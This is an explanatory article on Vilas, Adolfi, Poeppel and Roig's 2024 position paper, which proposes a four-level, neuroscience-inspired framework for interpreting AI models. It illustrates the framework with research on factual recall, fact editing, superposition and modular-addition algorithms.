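# "An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience": the 2024 position paper by Vilas, Adolfi, Poeppel and Roig

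## What problem does the paper address, and why does it turn to cognitive neuroscience?

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) is a position paper about how researchers should explain what happens inside AI models. It argues for a view and reports no experiments. Its four authors come from neuroscience and computer science. Martina G. Vilas and Federico Adolfi were at the Ernst Strüngmann Institute for Neuroscience in Frankfurt, and Vilas was also in the computer science department of the city's Goethe University. David Poeppel, who studies how the brain handles speech and language, was at the same institute and in the psychology department of New York University. Gemma Roig was in computer science at Goethe University and at the Hessian Center for AI. The four posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in June 2024 and presented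 it that July in Vienna at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences.

Vilas, Adolfi, Poeppel and Roig argue that people who study the insides of AI models have run into difficulties that researchers in cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces mental abilities, faced long before. Neuroscientists worked out ways of coping with them that AI researchers could borrow.

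### Inner interpretability and its critics

A neural network consists of simple arithmetic units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron adds up the numbers that reach it, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts these weights to improve the network's outputs, so no engineer writes the rules that the finished network follows. Most language models use a design called the transformer, whose layers contain attention modules, which move information between the words of a text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each word separately. The numbers that pass through the network at a given point are its activations, and researchers call them a representation when they carry information about something, such as the city a landmark stands in. An engineer can examine every weight and activation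 without knowing what the network is doing with them.

In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) use the term "inner interpretability" for methods that describe a network's internal structures and representations in terms people can understand. Vilas and colleagues narrow it to research on how those structures and representations produce a model's abilities. The motivation is partly practical, since someone who knows how a model reaches its answers may be able to predict its behaviour better, remove harmful content from it or design a more efficient one.

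Much of the work relies on interfering with the network. In ablation, researchers switch a part off and watch what changes. If a neuron in an image classifier really does respond to dogs and nothing else, Räuker and colleagues explain, the classifier should get worse at recognising dogs without it. Activation patching is subtler, because it transplants activity from one run of a model into another. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe a version called causal tracing. The researcher gives the model the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", and in their example the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Random noise added to the representation of "The Space Needle" brings that down to 0.001. The researcher then runs the noisy prompt again, but copies the original activity back in at one place, and measures how much of the probability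 returns:

tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy)

An effect of 1 means that restoring the activity brought the answer back completely, and an effect of 0 means it made no difference. Researchers repeat this across words and layers to map where the model carries information about the fact.

By 2022 some researchers in the field doubted that such maps were achieving much. Räuker and colleagues called the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive". They wrote that researchers often mistake a hypothesis for a conclusion, for example by calling a neuron a wheel detector because a picture that excites it looks like a wheel, without testing the claim. They also complained that many publications highlight a method's best results, often on toy models, and that few of the tools help engineers find faults in real systems. Vilas and colleagues group these complaints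 into two problems, a false sense of understanding and weak generalisation to realistic models and problems. They add a third, that the field has never agreed on what it means to understand a model mechanistically. Without such an agreement, researchers tend to pursue questions that suit their tools.

Räuker and colleagues want interpretability to become more like engineering, with benchmarks that measure, for example, whether a tool helps someone find a flaw that another person has planted in a model. Vilas and colleagues think the trouble starts earlier, with the lack of a shared idea of what a finished explanation would contain, and they turn to neuroscience for help with this. Barrett, Morcos and Macke had already compared the two fields in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, which described the analysis of representations as a challenge that machine learning and computational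 neuroscience share. Vilas and colleagues say researchers have overlooked that the two fields also face matching criticisms, and that neuroscientists have had longer to answer them.

### Marr and Poggio's levels

The answer they favour goes back to *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976), which argues that a nervous system needs explaining at four "nearly independent" levels: the nature of the computation, the algorithm that carries it out, the particular mechanisms the algorithm requires, and the hardware. In long addition, for example, the computation is the sum of two numbers. The algorithm adds the columns from right to left and carries. It needs mechanisms for adding two digits and for storing the carried digit. The hardware may be pencil and paper or a set of transistors, and a person could know everything about the transistors without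 discovering that the device adds.

The levels are only nearly independent, because the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms. Vilas and colleagues adapt all four levels to AI models and want to use this dependence, since a finding at one level limits what can be true at the others. They argue for this approach with three comparisons between the fields.

### Finding a part and explaining it

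Philosophers of science describe a mechanistic explanation as an account of the parts, their activities and their organisation that together produce a phenomenon. Vilas and colleagues complain that many interpretability studies stop at identifying the parts. A team finds a neuron that causally affects the output, or a circuit (a subset of the network's parts and connections said to produce a particular behaviour), but does not establish what that neuron or circuit does. Saying that a layer "encodes" a fact can hide this gap, because the verb suggests an activity without describing one.

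Their example is fact editing. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing on language models and found the largest average effects in fairly early MLP layers. They then built an editing method, ROME, which changes the weights of one such layer so that the model gives a new answer, for instance that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. These edits work well, which seemed to confirm that causal tracing had located where the model stores facts.

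Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. They traced each fact, then tried to edit it at nine different layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. Edits at layer 6, ROME's usual target, averaged 99%, but edits at every other layer they tried except the last also averaged above 96%. The tracing results for a fact also did not predict how well an edit would work. The correlation between tracing effect and success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised the figure to 94.8%.

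Hase and colleagues suspected that the editing task was too unlike causal tracing, so they tried others, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The best match came from editing the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt, which is almost causal tracing done as an edit. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in edit success. They argue that where a model carries information about a fact is a different question from where an engineer should intervene to change it, so they do not conclude that the tracing maps are wrong. They suspect that many layers could store a fact and that an edit in one can override what the others contribute. This puzzles them, because reordering a transformer's layers normally damages it badly. They tested only short English prompts on two models, neither larger than GPT-J.

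Vilas and colleagues see this result as a consequence of an incomplete account of the mechanism. Researchers had identified which layers mattered and assigned them the function of storing the fact, but had not explained step by step how the model produces its answer. Vilas and colleagues' summary of the experiment is imprecise and could be read as saying that edits in the located layers failed. Those edits worked, but the map did not show where editing works best, as had been expected of it. The argument still holds, since a location that offers no guidance on where to intervene explains little. That a fuller account would have done better is a guess, which Vilas and colleagues qualify with "perhaps".

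Vilas and colleagues use speech as their example from neuroscience. Researchers had long known which brain circuits are causally involved in processing speech. According to Vilas and colleagues, they understood what the individual structures contribute only after someone proposed, on theoretical and experimental grounds, the computational steps that speech processing requires. Researchers then knew what to look for in each structure. In *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) write that early brain-imaging studies of language gave inconsistent results, and that treating a location as an explanation led to "egregious misinterpretations" in the popular press.

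### Choosing the scale

A researcher who does want the whole mechanism must still decide how finely to divide the network. The units could be single neurons, circuits, whole modules or patterns spread across many neurons. Vilas and colleagues call this the level of abstraction, and they complain that researchers mostly inherit the choice from earlier studies. The level of abstraction is separate from Marr and Poggio's levels because it concerns only how to divide the network itself.

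Much interpretability work assumed that individual neurons represent things a person can name, and some do. Others respond to several unrelated things, and Räuker and colleagues warn that interpretations of these neurons are more likely to be wrong or incomplete. A leading explanation is superposition. A network with more features to represent than neurons can give each feature a direction in activation space, meaning a particular combination of activity across many neurons, and let the combinations overlap. Inspecting such a network one neuron at a time will therefore show pieces of many features mixed together. Vilas and colleagues also cite work, some of it by Adolfi and Vilas, suggesting that searching for explanations at the finest scale may be computationally infeasible in large models.

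Neuroscientists call this the mapping problem, the difficulty of matching the basic parts of cognition with synapses, neurons and brain regions. For spoken language, Poeppel and Adolfi list cognitive parts such as syllables, phonemes and intonation contours, each supported by evidence as varied as brain injuries and comparisons between languages. The cognitive and neural parts may differ so much in how finely they are divided that none of them correspond, and Poeppel and Adolfi allow that the concepts themselves might not fit. Vilas and colleagues propose judging a level of abstraction by how well it lets researchers match the two. For example, theories of speech recognition had long included segmentation, the cutting of continuous sound into pieces. To see how the brain does this, researchers found it useful to set aside the wiring between neurons and study oscillations, the rhythmic activity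 of groups of neurons.

Poeppel co-wrote the studies that the paper cites for both speech examples, and it is he and his co-authors who call the work on oscillations "productive". In the AI half of the comparison, superposition does show that a scale chosen by habit can mislead. But much of the work on it came from researchers who start with the network's smallest parts, among them Chris Olah's group at the AI company Anthropic. They revised their unit of analysis without guidance from a theory of cognition.

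### Up from the parts or down from the ability

Top-down researchers start with a predefined concept or operation and search the network for it, while bottom-up researchers such as Olah start with the smallest elements and work upwards. Bottom-up research is usually called mechanistic interpretability. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes it as one approach within inner interpretability, which aims to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. Vilas and colleagues find the label confusing, since top-down researchers study mechanisms too.

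Neuroscience offers some good reasons to start from the bottom. In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (2020), an essay that a journal had rejected in 2001, György Buzsáki objects that brain researchers take terms such as "attention" or "volition" from philosophy and psychology and assume that each must correspond to something in the brain. Suppose that a scanning experiment on greed finds three active regions. The activity might reflect a change in the subjects' heart rate, or a critic might say that the task measured stinginess. Buzsáki had met this problem in research on theta oscillations, a rhythm in the hippocampus. One of his mentors, who worked with cats, linked the rhythm to orienting towards a stimulus, while another, who worked with rats, linked it to voluntary movement. Whenever Buzsáki and others tried to show theta in an animal that was not moving, they were told that it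 was "planning" to move. After fifty years and hundreds of experiments, there was still no agreed answer. Buzsáki's remedy was to record large groups of neurons and build a vocabulary for behaviour from what the brain does.

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, has the same worry about artificial networks. Image classifiers reliably contain a detector for dog heads, but a researcher looking for it may think they have found it in an earlier layer that detects only snouts, fur and eyes, because those together predict a dog's head very well. Researchers can find false support for plausible ideas in this way, so Olah prefers to study small pieces of a network "without an a priori theory". A claim about what a small enough circuit does is a matter of mathematical reasoning. Olah wants researchers to build larger abstractions on top of circuits and return to the circuits when a claim needs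 checking, just as mathematicians can return to their axioms though they seldom work from them.

Artificial networks also have advantages over brains as objects of study, which Olah lists in an earlier note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise, and return to the same unchanged neurons the next day. They can read the strength of every connection, delete or rewrite any part, and share identical copies of a network between laboratories. There can also be far fewer neurons to study. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million, while the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, have about a thousand distinct ones. If neuroscientists failed to explain the brain by working up from its parts, it may be because they could not observe or manipulate enough of them.

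In a 2020 commentary replying to Buzsáki, Poeppel and Adolfi doubt that anyone really works upwards from the parts alone. They compare two ways of studying the barn owl. A researcher can start from the owl's ability to locate sounds in the dark and ask what mechanism makes it possible, or start from certain neurons that receive signals through fibres of systematically varying length and ask what this mechanism is for. Hardly anyone would measure those fibres so carefully without already suspecting that they had to do with locating sounds. Poeppel and Adolfi point out that Buzsáki's own descriptions tend to open with a psychological idea, move to the neurons and return to psychology, a pattern they call the "implementation sandwich". Vilas and colleagues make the same objection in AI. A bottom-up researcher still chooses which components to examine, which inputs to vary and which outputs count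 as a response, and then a person interprets the result. Olah's dog-head detector arguably fits the pattern, since its name comes from the human vocabulary.

The paper uses the connectome, a complete map of a brain's connections, as a cautionary example. Sporns, Tononi and Kötter (2005) proposed the term in *The Human Connectome* and expected the map to yield "new mechanistic insights" into brain function. Gomez-Marin (2021), in *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, argued that such projects tend to overpromise and underdeliver because they confuse a map of one level with an account of how levels relate. Vilas and colleagues agree, and name the Human Connectome Project as an example of brain mapping "at the finest levels of detail". But human maps have been far coarser than that, so the project is a poor test of the bottom-up idea. The first human map, which was made in 2008 and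 which the review *Connectomes* calls a "macro-connectome", came from brain scans and showed connections within and between regions of the cortex.

Smaller animals are a fairer test. Researchers spent more than ten years mapping the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 2024 others completed a map of the fruit fly's roughly 140,000, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. On the worm, Poeppel and Adolfi quote the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who granted that the map had supported many elegant experiments but said that it "by itself has not explained anything". Olah could fairly answer that a wiring diagram leaves out the strength of the connections, which AI researchers know for their networks. Poeppel and Adolfi's other example is harder for him to answer. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience's methods to a computer chip that ran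 old video games. They had complete access to the chip, but the methods still did not reveal how it worked. Full access is therefore not enough to make every method work. It may be enough for some, since people do reverse-engineer programs by reading the code. A 2022 essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, suggests treating a network's parameters as such a code, "if we can somehow understand them".

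The remaining worry is scale, because bottom-up studies usually begin with small networks and simple tasks. Vilas and colleagues write that most of these studies assume, without any guarantee, that their methods will carry over to large networks. Olah acknowledges the problem. He hopes that features will turn out to form orderly families or that other AI systems can do part of the work, but he calls these ideas "extremely speculative".

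Vilas and colleagues conclude that top-down and bottom-up work must proceed together, each correcting the other, and they accept that top-down findings can mislead when researchers leave their assumptions untested. They call the combination "necessary", citing Poeppel and Adolfi, who in 2020 rejected the choice between the two and compared the situation to that of physics and chemistry around 1900, when physicists had to change their own concepts before the two sciences fitted together. That argument, by two of the paper's own authors, was about brains, and the paper describes no AI study in which combined work succeeded after one direction alone had failed. The opposing camps partly agree, however. Buzsáki accepted by 2020 that setting theory against method "cannot be the right solution", and Olah wants abstractions in the end. Vilas and colleagues add a procedure for the joint work. It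 ties each finding to one of the four levels and then exposes the whole account to severe tests, which would very probably show the account to be false if it were false.

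## How does the framework explain what a model does?

Vilas and colleagues illustrate their four levels with factual recall, which lets a language model complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Many teams had studied factual recall by 2024, so there were findings to place at every level.

### The problem: completing a fact

At the computational level, researchers specify which outputs the system produces for which inputs, but not how it produces them. Vilas and colleagues define a fact as a triple (S, R, A) of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). A set of such triples forms a fact domain D, such as political geography. Factual recall takes a triple from D with its attribute missing, written (S, R, ⊥), and returns a completed triple that belongs to D. If a country has two official languages, either one is a correct completion.

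This definition describes a capacity, but researchers can observe only behaviour, and different capacities can produce the same behaviour. An image classifier that groups cats with dogs may have learned an abstract idea of an animal, or it may be using background cues that happened to accompany animals in its training images. Similarly, a model asked for capitals could always name the country's largest city. It would be right about France, Japan and Egypt, but it would answer "Istanbul" for Turkey. Testers can expose such a shortcut only with questions on which the two capacities lead to different answers, so Vilas and colleagues want custom-built test sets. They also point out that some problems are easy to write down but impossible for a transformer to solve, so theorists can rule out some proposals before running an experiment.

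The choice of problem also affects what we expect a model to do. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) start from the problem engineers train a model to solve, predicting the next piece of text. On that view, a model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where this ought to be irrelevant. They report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing. The definition of factual recall gives no reason to expect this gap.

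### An algorithm that adds up scores

The second level describes the steps, which Vilas and colleagues adapt from *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024). That paper mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an open language model. AttributeBoost takes the subject, the relation or both together and scores every word in a fixed vocabulary, giving related words higher scores. AttributeCombine merges the three resulting lists of scores, and AttributeMax returns the word with the highest combined score. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the procedure, and the scores are combined by addition.

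| Word | Boost from "France" | Boost from "capital" | Boost from both together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| French | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| London | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Berlin | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

"France" alone would have produced "French", and "capital" alone would have produced "London". Paris wins because every list supports it.

Chughtai and colleagues found this pattern in the model's attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention module. Every component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so they could calculate how much each head raised the score of each word, and which part of the prompt the contribution came from. Some heads drew on the subject, some on the relation and some on both, while the MLPs also raised the scores of many words that fitted the relation. They classed a head as a subject head if the subject contributed,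 on average, more than ten times as much as the relation. Subject heads often raise the scores of words that don't answer the question. For example, one that raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan still does so when the prompt is about Jordan's country. This is what one would expect if the model adds up separate contributions, rather than first working out the question and then looking up a single answer.

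The paper's algorithm is simpler than the mechanism behind it. In the account that Chughtai and colleagues build on, early MLP layers first gather many facts about the subject at its last word, and attention heads then move some of them to the end of the prompt. AttributeBoost combines both stages in one step. Chughtai and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten highest-scoring words, though it usually ranked first.

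### Primitives: key-value memories

AttributeBoost describes what a step achieves but not which basic operation achieves it. Basic operations belong to the third level, the primitives. Marr and Poggio included such a level in their 1976 scheme, but later versions dropped it, leaving the three levels that most cognitive scientists know. Vilas and colleagues bring it back in a somewhat different role, as a list of cognitive parts that researchers must match to parts of the network. A primitive needs theoretical grounding, plenty of evidence and some way for the system to implement it. Training can produce primitives, so they are not the same as the neurons and activation functions that engineers put in at the start.

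Their candidate for AttributeBoost is a key-value memory. Each entry consists of two vectors, or lists of numbers. The key responds to a pattern in the input, and the value supplies the information that goes with it. An MLP layer has just this form. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) gives the layer's formula in terms of two matrices, and multiplying it out row by row gives:

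MLP(x) = σ(k₁ · x) v₁ + σ(k₂ · x) v₂ + … + σ(kₘ · x) vₘ

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, each key k is a row of the first matrix, and each value v is a row of the second. The product k · x measures how well the input matches the key. The function σ is fixed in advance, and a common choice sets negative matches to zero. If the vector for France matches one key with a strength of 2 and no other key, the layer's output is twice that key's value, which might raise the scores of "Paris", "French" and "Europe" together.

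With m entries and vectors of length d, the layer has 2md adjustable numbers, and the same work proves that the number of associations it can store grows almost in proportion to that total. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs such a memory by hand, using three entries for each pair of a subject and an attribute. Adding the vectors for a subject and a relation then retrieves the right attribute every time. An MLP can therefore serve as a key-value memory, but these results don't establish whether trained language models use their MLPs this way.

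### Implementation and mutual constraints

The implementation level consists of the parts of the network that carry out the primitives. Vilas and colleagues consider both MLP and attention layers suitable, because earlier studies had found key-value memories in each. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* proves that a simple one-layer transformer can store its facts in either type of layer, so this theoretical result also leaves both options open.

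Researchers can then use findings at one level to narrow the options at the others. The algorithm needs an operation that boosts several related words at once. A key-value memory would do this, so researchers can look for a part of the model whose keys respond to "France" and whose values boost words associated with it. The model's parts also limit which algorithms are possible. An MLP processes each word's position separately, so it cannot combine "France" with "capital" unless attention has already brought the two together. If an MLP produces the joint boost in the table, the algorithm therefore needs an earlier step in which attention does this.

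The limits can also apply at the top level. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of facts, such as "the mother of the wife of x". For a transformer that answers without writing out the intermediate steps, the paper's constructions need either an MLP that grows with the number of facts or word vectors that grow exponentially with the length of the chain. The paper proves that little improvement on this is possible. If the model may write out the steps, this trade-off largely disappears. A researcher should therefore hesitate to credit a model of fixed size with the ability to follow chains of any length without writing out the steps.

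### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the short chain of steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They built a substitute for the model in which 30 million features, units that often stand for something a person can name, replace the neurons in the MLPs. They drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another on this prompt and grouped those with related meanings. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". Features for Dallas also favoured "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

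The graph describes the substitute model, so the team tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged but weakened another group of features that pushes the model to name a capital. When they suppressed that group directly, the model no longer answered with a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

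The computational problem is to recall two facts in a row, with the attribute from the first serving as the subject of the second. Of the four levels, the algorithm is the best supported. It has an intermediate step that researchers can swap, a parallel shortcut, and a final stage in which "Texas" and "capital" both raise "Austin", much as in the table. The primitives are missing. The graph shows that one group of features raises another, but not that a key-value lookup is responsible. At the implementation level, the team copied the attention patterns from the original model and held them fixed, so the graph does not explain why information moved where it did. In Vilas and colleagues' terms, this is a good mechanistic sketch with gaps at the two lower levels. The example was also chosen from the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter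 of the prompts they tried.

Later work has found the intermediate step in more questions and in a smaller model. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automated method that recovered it in 97 of 100 similar questions, half about US states and half about countries. A human check found it in two more. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that the California swap also produced "Sacramento" in Gemma-3-4B-it, a much smaller model. In that model, "Texas" was readable at the word "Dallas" from layer 6. It became readable at the end of the prompt at layer 23, three layers before "Austin" did.

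The evidence does not, however, show that language models have a general capacity to chain facts. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their written reasoning switched off. The models chained two remembered facts correctly only 37–64% of the time, and chains of four or more at most 12% of the time, although they knew every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, accuracy was at least 94% for chains of up to three. The models therefore seem to have trouble combining facts from memory rather than chaining facts in general. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also disputes that models work through the steps in order. In longer chains, knowledge needed for a later step can appear in earlier layers, and direct shortcuts seem to matter more in weaker models and on harder questions.

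Vilas and colleagues' definition of recall covers only questions that have an answer in the domain, but another case in Lindsey and colleagues' work suggests changing it. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it could find no record of such a person. The team found "can't answer" features that are active by default when the model acts as an assistant. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When the team artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport. The interventions had to be strong, which the researchers take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Even so, a definition of recall for a chatbot clearly needs "unknown" among its permitted outputs, and Vilas and colleagues expected theirs to need revision.

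### Less settled lower levels

The idea that facts are stored in particular MLP layers has not held up well. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models. Early MLP layers had the largest effects in the GPT and Llama models, but early attention layers did in the Qwen-based ones. One check gave a conflicting result, because cutting those attention layers out of the traced path hardly reduced the effect. The researchers attributed this to the check itself and switched to blocking each module's output over five layers at a time, which again pointed to attention. The four models they present in detail each have at most 1.5 billion parameters.

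In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with 2,000 facts each. In one example, they asked for Angela Merkel's mother tongue while feeding many of the layers the activity for Bill Gates. They then searched for a path, a minimal set of layers that had to process Merkel's own representation for the model to answer "German". Paths averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial word vectors as one step. The path skipped at least one layer for 33% of the facts in Llama and 79% in Qwen. For about four in five facts, they also found a second, deeper path.

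This may explain why Hase and colleagues could change a fact by editing almost any layer, regardless of what causal tracing showed. If recall takes several transformations, an edit may work by interfering with any necessary one, wherever the fact is stored. Hochman and colleagues do not know whether models ever normally use the second path.

The primitive is in doubt too. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on invented facts and found that the vector for each subject came to contain all its attributes, superimposed. The MLP only selected the attribute that matched the relation. When they froze the MLP and gave it new subject vectors that encoded different facts, it retrieved those facts, which it could not have done if it were a memory with the old facts stored in its weights. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes a related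 form of storage and suggests that this might make individual facts harder to edit. If large models work like Ravfogel's small ones, AttributeBoost needs a different primitive. The algorithm may have to change as well, since a selector uses the relation to pick out an attribute instead of adding up separate lists of scores.

The formula for key-value memory is also not enough evidence for a primitive, because it holds for every MLP of that design, whatever the network has learned. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, shows that retrieving stored information and combining input features into a new one are mathematically equivalent descriptions of the same matrix multiplication. Beckmann suggests dividing the largest weight that leads into an output feature by the sum of all the weights that do, ignoring signs. A result near 1 would point to recall, because a single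 input accounts for most of the total weight, and a result near 0 would point to combination. Nobody has yet shown that trained networks divide neatly on this measure.

### Do neural networks blur the levels?

Ku and colleagues consider Marr's levels productive for studying language models, but in a passage headed "Beyond Marr's Levels" they warn that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. They cite the additive mechanism of Chughtai and colleagues as a finding about implementation, while Vilas and colleagues use the same mechanism as their algorithm. Both choices are defensible, because adding up scores is a step that a person can follow, and adding outputs together is also how a transformer combines the work of its components.

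Vilas and colleagues anticipated part of this in an appendix on whether the levels are separable. They argue that computer science already formally distinguishes a problem from the algorithms that solve it, and that one can recognise the implementation level by its vocabulary of MLP layers, attention heads and activation functions. They concede that algorithms and primitives share a vocabulary. Whether an operation counts as a primitive depends on the evidence that it is a building block of the system.

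The first point is sound, since several algorithms can produce the same capacity. The second works for sorting descriptions, but a finding can be described correctly in both vocabularies, as the additive mechanism can, and the appendix gives no rule for deciding which level it then supports. A better reason to keep implementation separate is that different parts can do the same job, as Choe and colleagues' results suggest for attention and MLP layers. The distinction between algorithms and primitives is the weakest, and Beckmann's equivalence shows that mathematics alone can do little to strengthen it. However, Vilas and colleagues are not alone in wanting an extra level. Ku and colleagues note that Allen Newell and John Anderson, two pioneers of cognitive science, both suggested dividing the algorithmic level into the algorithms and the cognitive architecture that runs them.

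The framework can tolerate some blurring between levels because it relies on them constraining one another. Ku and colleagues also mention that some advocates of neural networks as models of the mind have argued that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation. The appendix does not address this more radical doubt. If it were true of parts of a language model, researchers might find no human-understandable algorithm for the second level.

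## How should explanations be tested, and what research do the authors ask for?

An explanation of factual recall can go wrong at any of the four levels, so Vilas and colleagues want researchers to derive falsifiable predictions from it. Their sample hypothesis is that MLP modules in a model's middle layers extract a subject's attributes at the words that name the subject, by acting as key-value memories. This covers only one step of the mechanism, and they say a real study would need hypotheses about every step.

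### From a hypothesis to a severe test

If the hypothesis is correct, some keys in an MLP's weights should respond strongly to the subject, and the values paired with those keys should raise the scores of related words.

Vilas and colleagues ask that such predictions at least differ from what a researcher would expect of an untrained model. An MLP layer in a language model has thousands of keys, and even with random weights some will match "France" fairly well by chance, so the first prediction is weak on its own. The second is better, because in a random network the paired values are no more likely to favour "Paris" than any other word.

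A trained model could match both predictions and still work differently. The weights show what a layer could do, but not whether the model relies on it. There may also be a rival mechanism, such as the selecting MLP that Ravfogel and colleagues found in small transformers. Their experiment with a frozen MLP can help distinguish the two mechanisms because each should produce a different result.

That comes close to a severe test, an idea Vilas and colleagues take from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo. They tell researchers to ask how likely a method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent when it is. If 90 out of 100 networks without the mechanism would pass a test, passing is weak evidence that a network has it. Fact editing was a weak test of where a model stores facts for this reason, since Hase and colleagues could edit successfully at almost any layer.

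Researchers can find out how often a method supports a false hypothesis by trying it on a system whose design they know, as Jonas and Kording did with their computer chip. AI researchers can build such systems themselves. For example, a tool called Tracr translates a written program into the weights of a transformer. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes benchmarks built with known circuits as the clearest established source of correct answers for methods that locate circuits. But constructed networks may be tidier than trained ones, so a method that does well on them could still fail on a language model.

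Vilas and colleagues also recommend studying when recall fails. A model may miss a fact because its training data never contained it, or because the wording of the prompt kept the model from retrieving it. The two failures look the same but presumably have different mechanisms, which a good explanation should distinguish. If the key-value account is right, the useful value should be missing in the first case and present but unused in the second. The explanation should also work on the prompts people actually write, which vary much more than "The capital of France is".

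Finally, they want researchers to check what stays the same when conditions change. A mechanism for recalling facts in general should work for literature as well as geography. It should normally also appear when the model is retrained from different starting weights, and ideally in larger models. Researchers often don't state which models their claims cover. This matters for the sample hypothesis because Choe and colleagues' comparison of model families rules out a claim about all transformers, but not necessarily one about GPT models.

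### When several explanations fit

There can be far more rival explanations than a researcher would guess. Méloux and colleagues (ICLR 2025) studied a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them, as bottom-up work usually does. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 combinations. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and searched for them in the network, they found 159 perfect mappings.

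More than one explanation can pass the field's usual checks. XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide little behaviour for telling rival explanations apart, but a larger network also has many more subsets to choose from. Méloux and colleagues recommend Vilas and colleagues' framework as one way to address the problem. They did not apply it to their own circuits, so their results don't show how many of the 45,000 combinations it would eliminate.

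Vilas and colleagues take their example of competing mechanisms from *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which studies networks that do modular addition. This is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. The networks added numbers modulo 59 and usually represented each number as a point on a circle. Earlier researchers had found a network that appeared to add the angles of the two points. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. Zhong and colleagues called this the clock algorithm and described an alternative, the pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint.

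The two algorithms give a candidate answer c different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to be added, and w sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. Both scores favour the right answer, but the pizza score also depends on the distance between a and b. It drops to zero when they are directly opposite each other, like 1 and 7 on a clock face, because their midpoint is then the centre, which is not in any slice.

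Zhong and colleagues could therefore test a prediction on which the two algorithms differ. They measured how little the right answer's score depended on that distance, on a scale from 0 to 1. A transformer with ordinary attention scored 0.85, as the clock algorithm would suggest, while one with constant attention scored 0.17. When they isolated a single circle in the second network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had tested only the clock formula might have accepted it. Changing the network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other, which is why Vilas and colleagues also cite the study as a warning about invariance.

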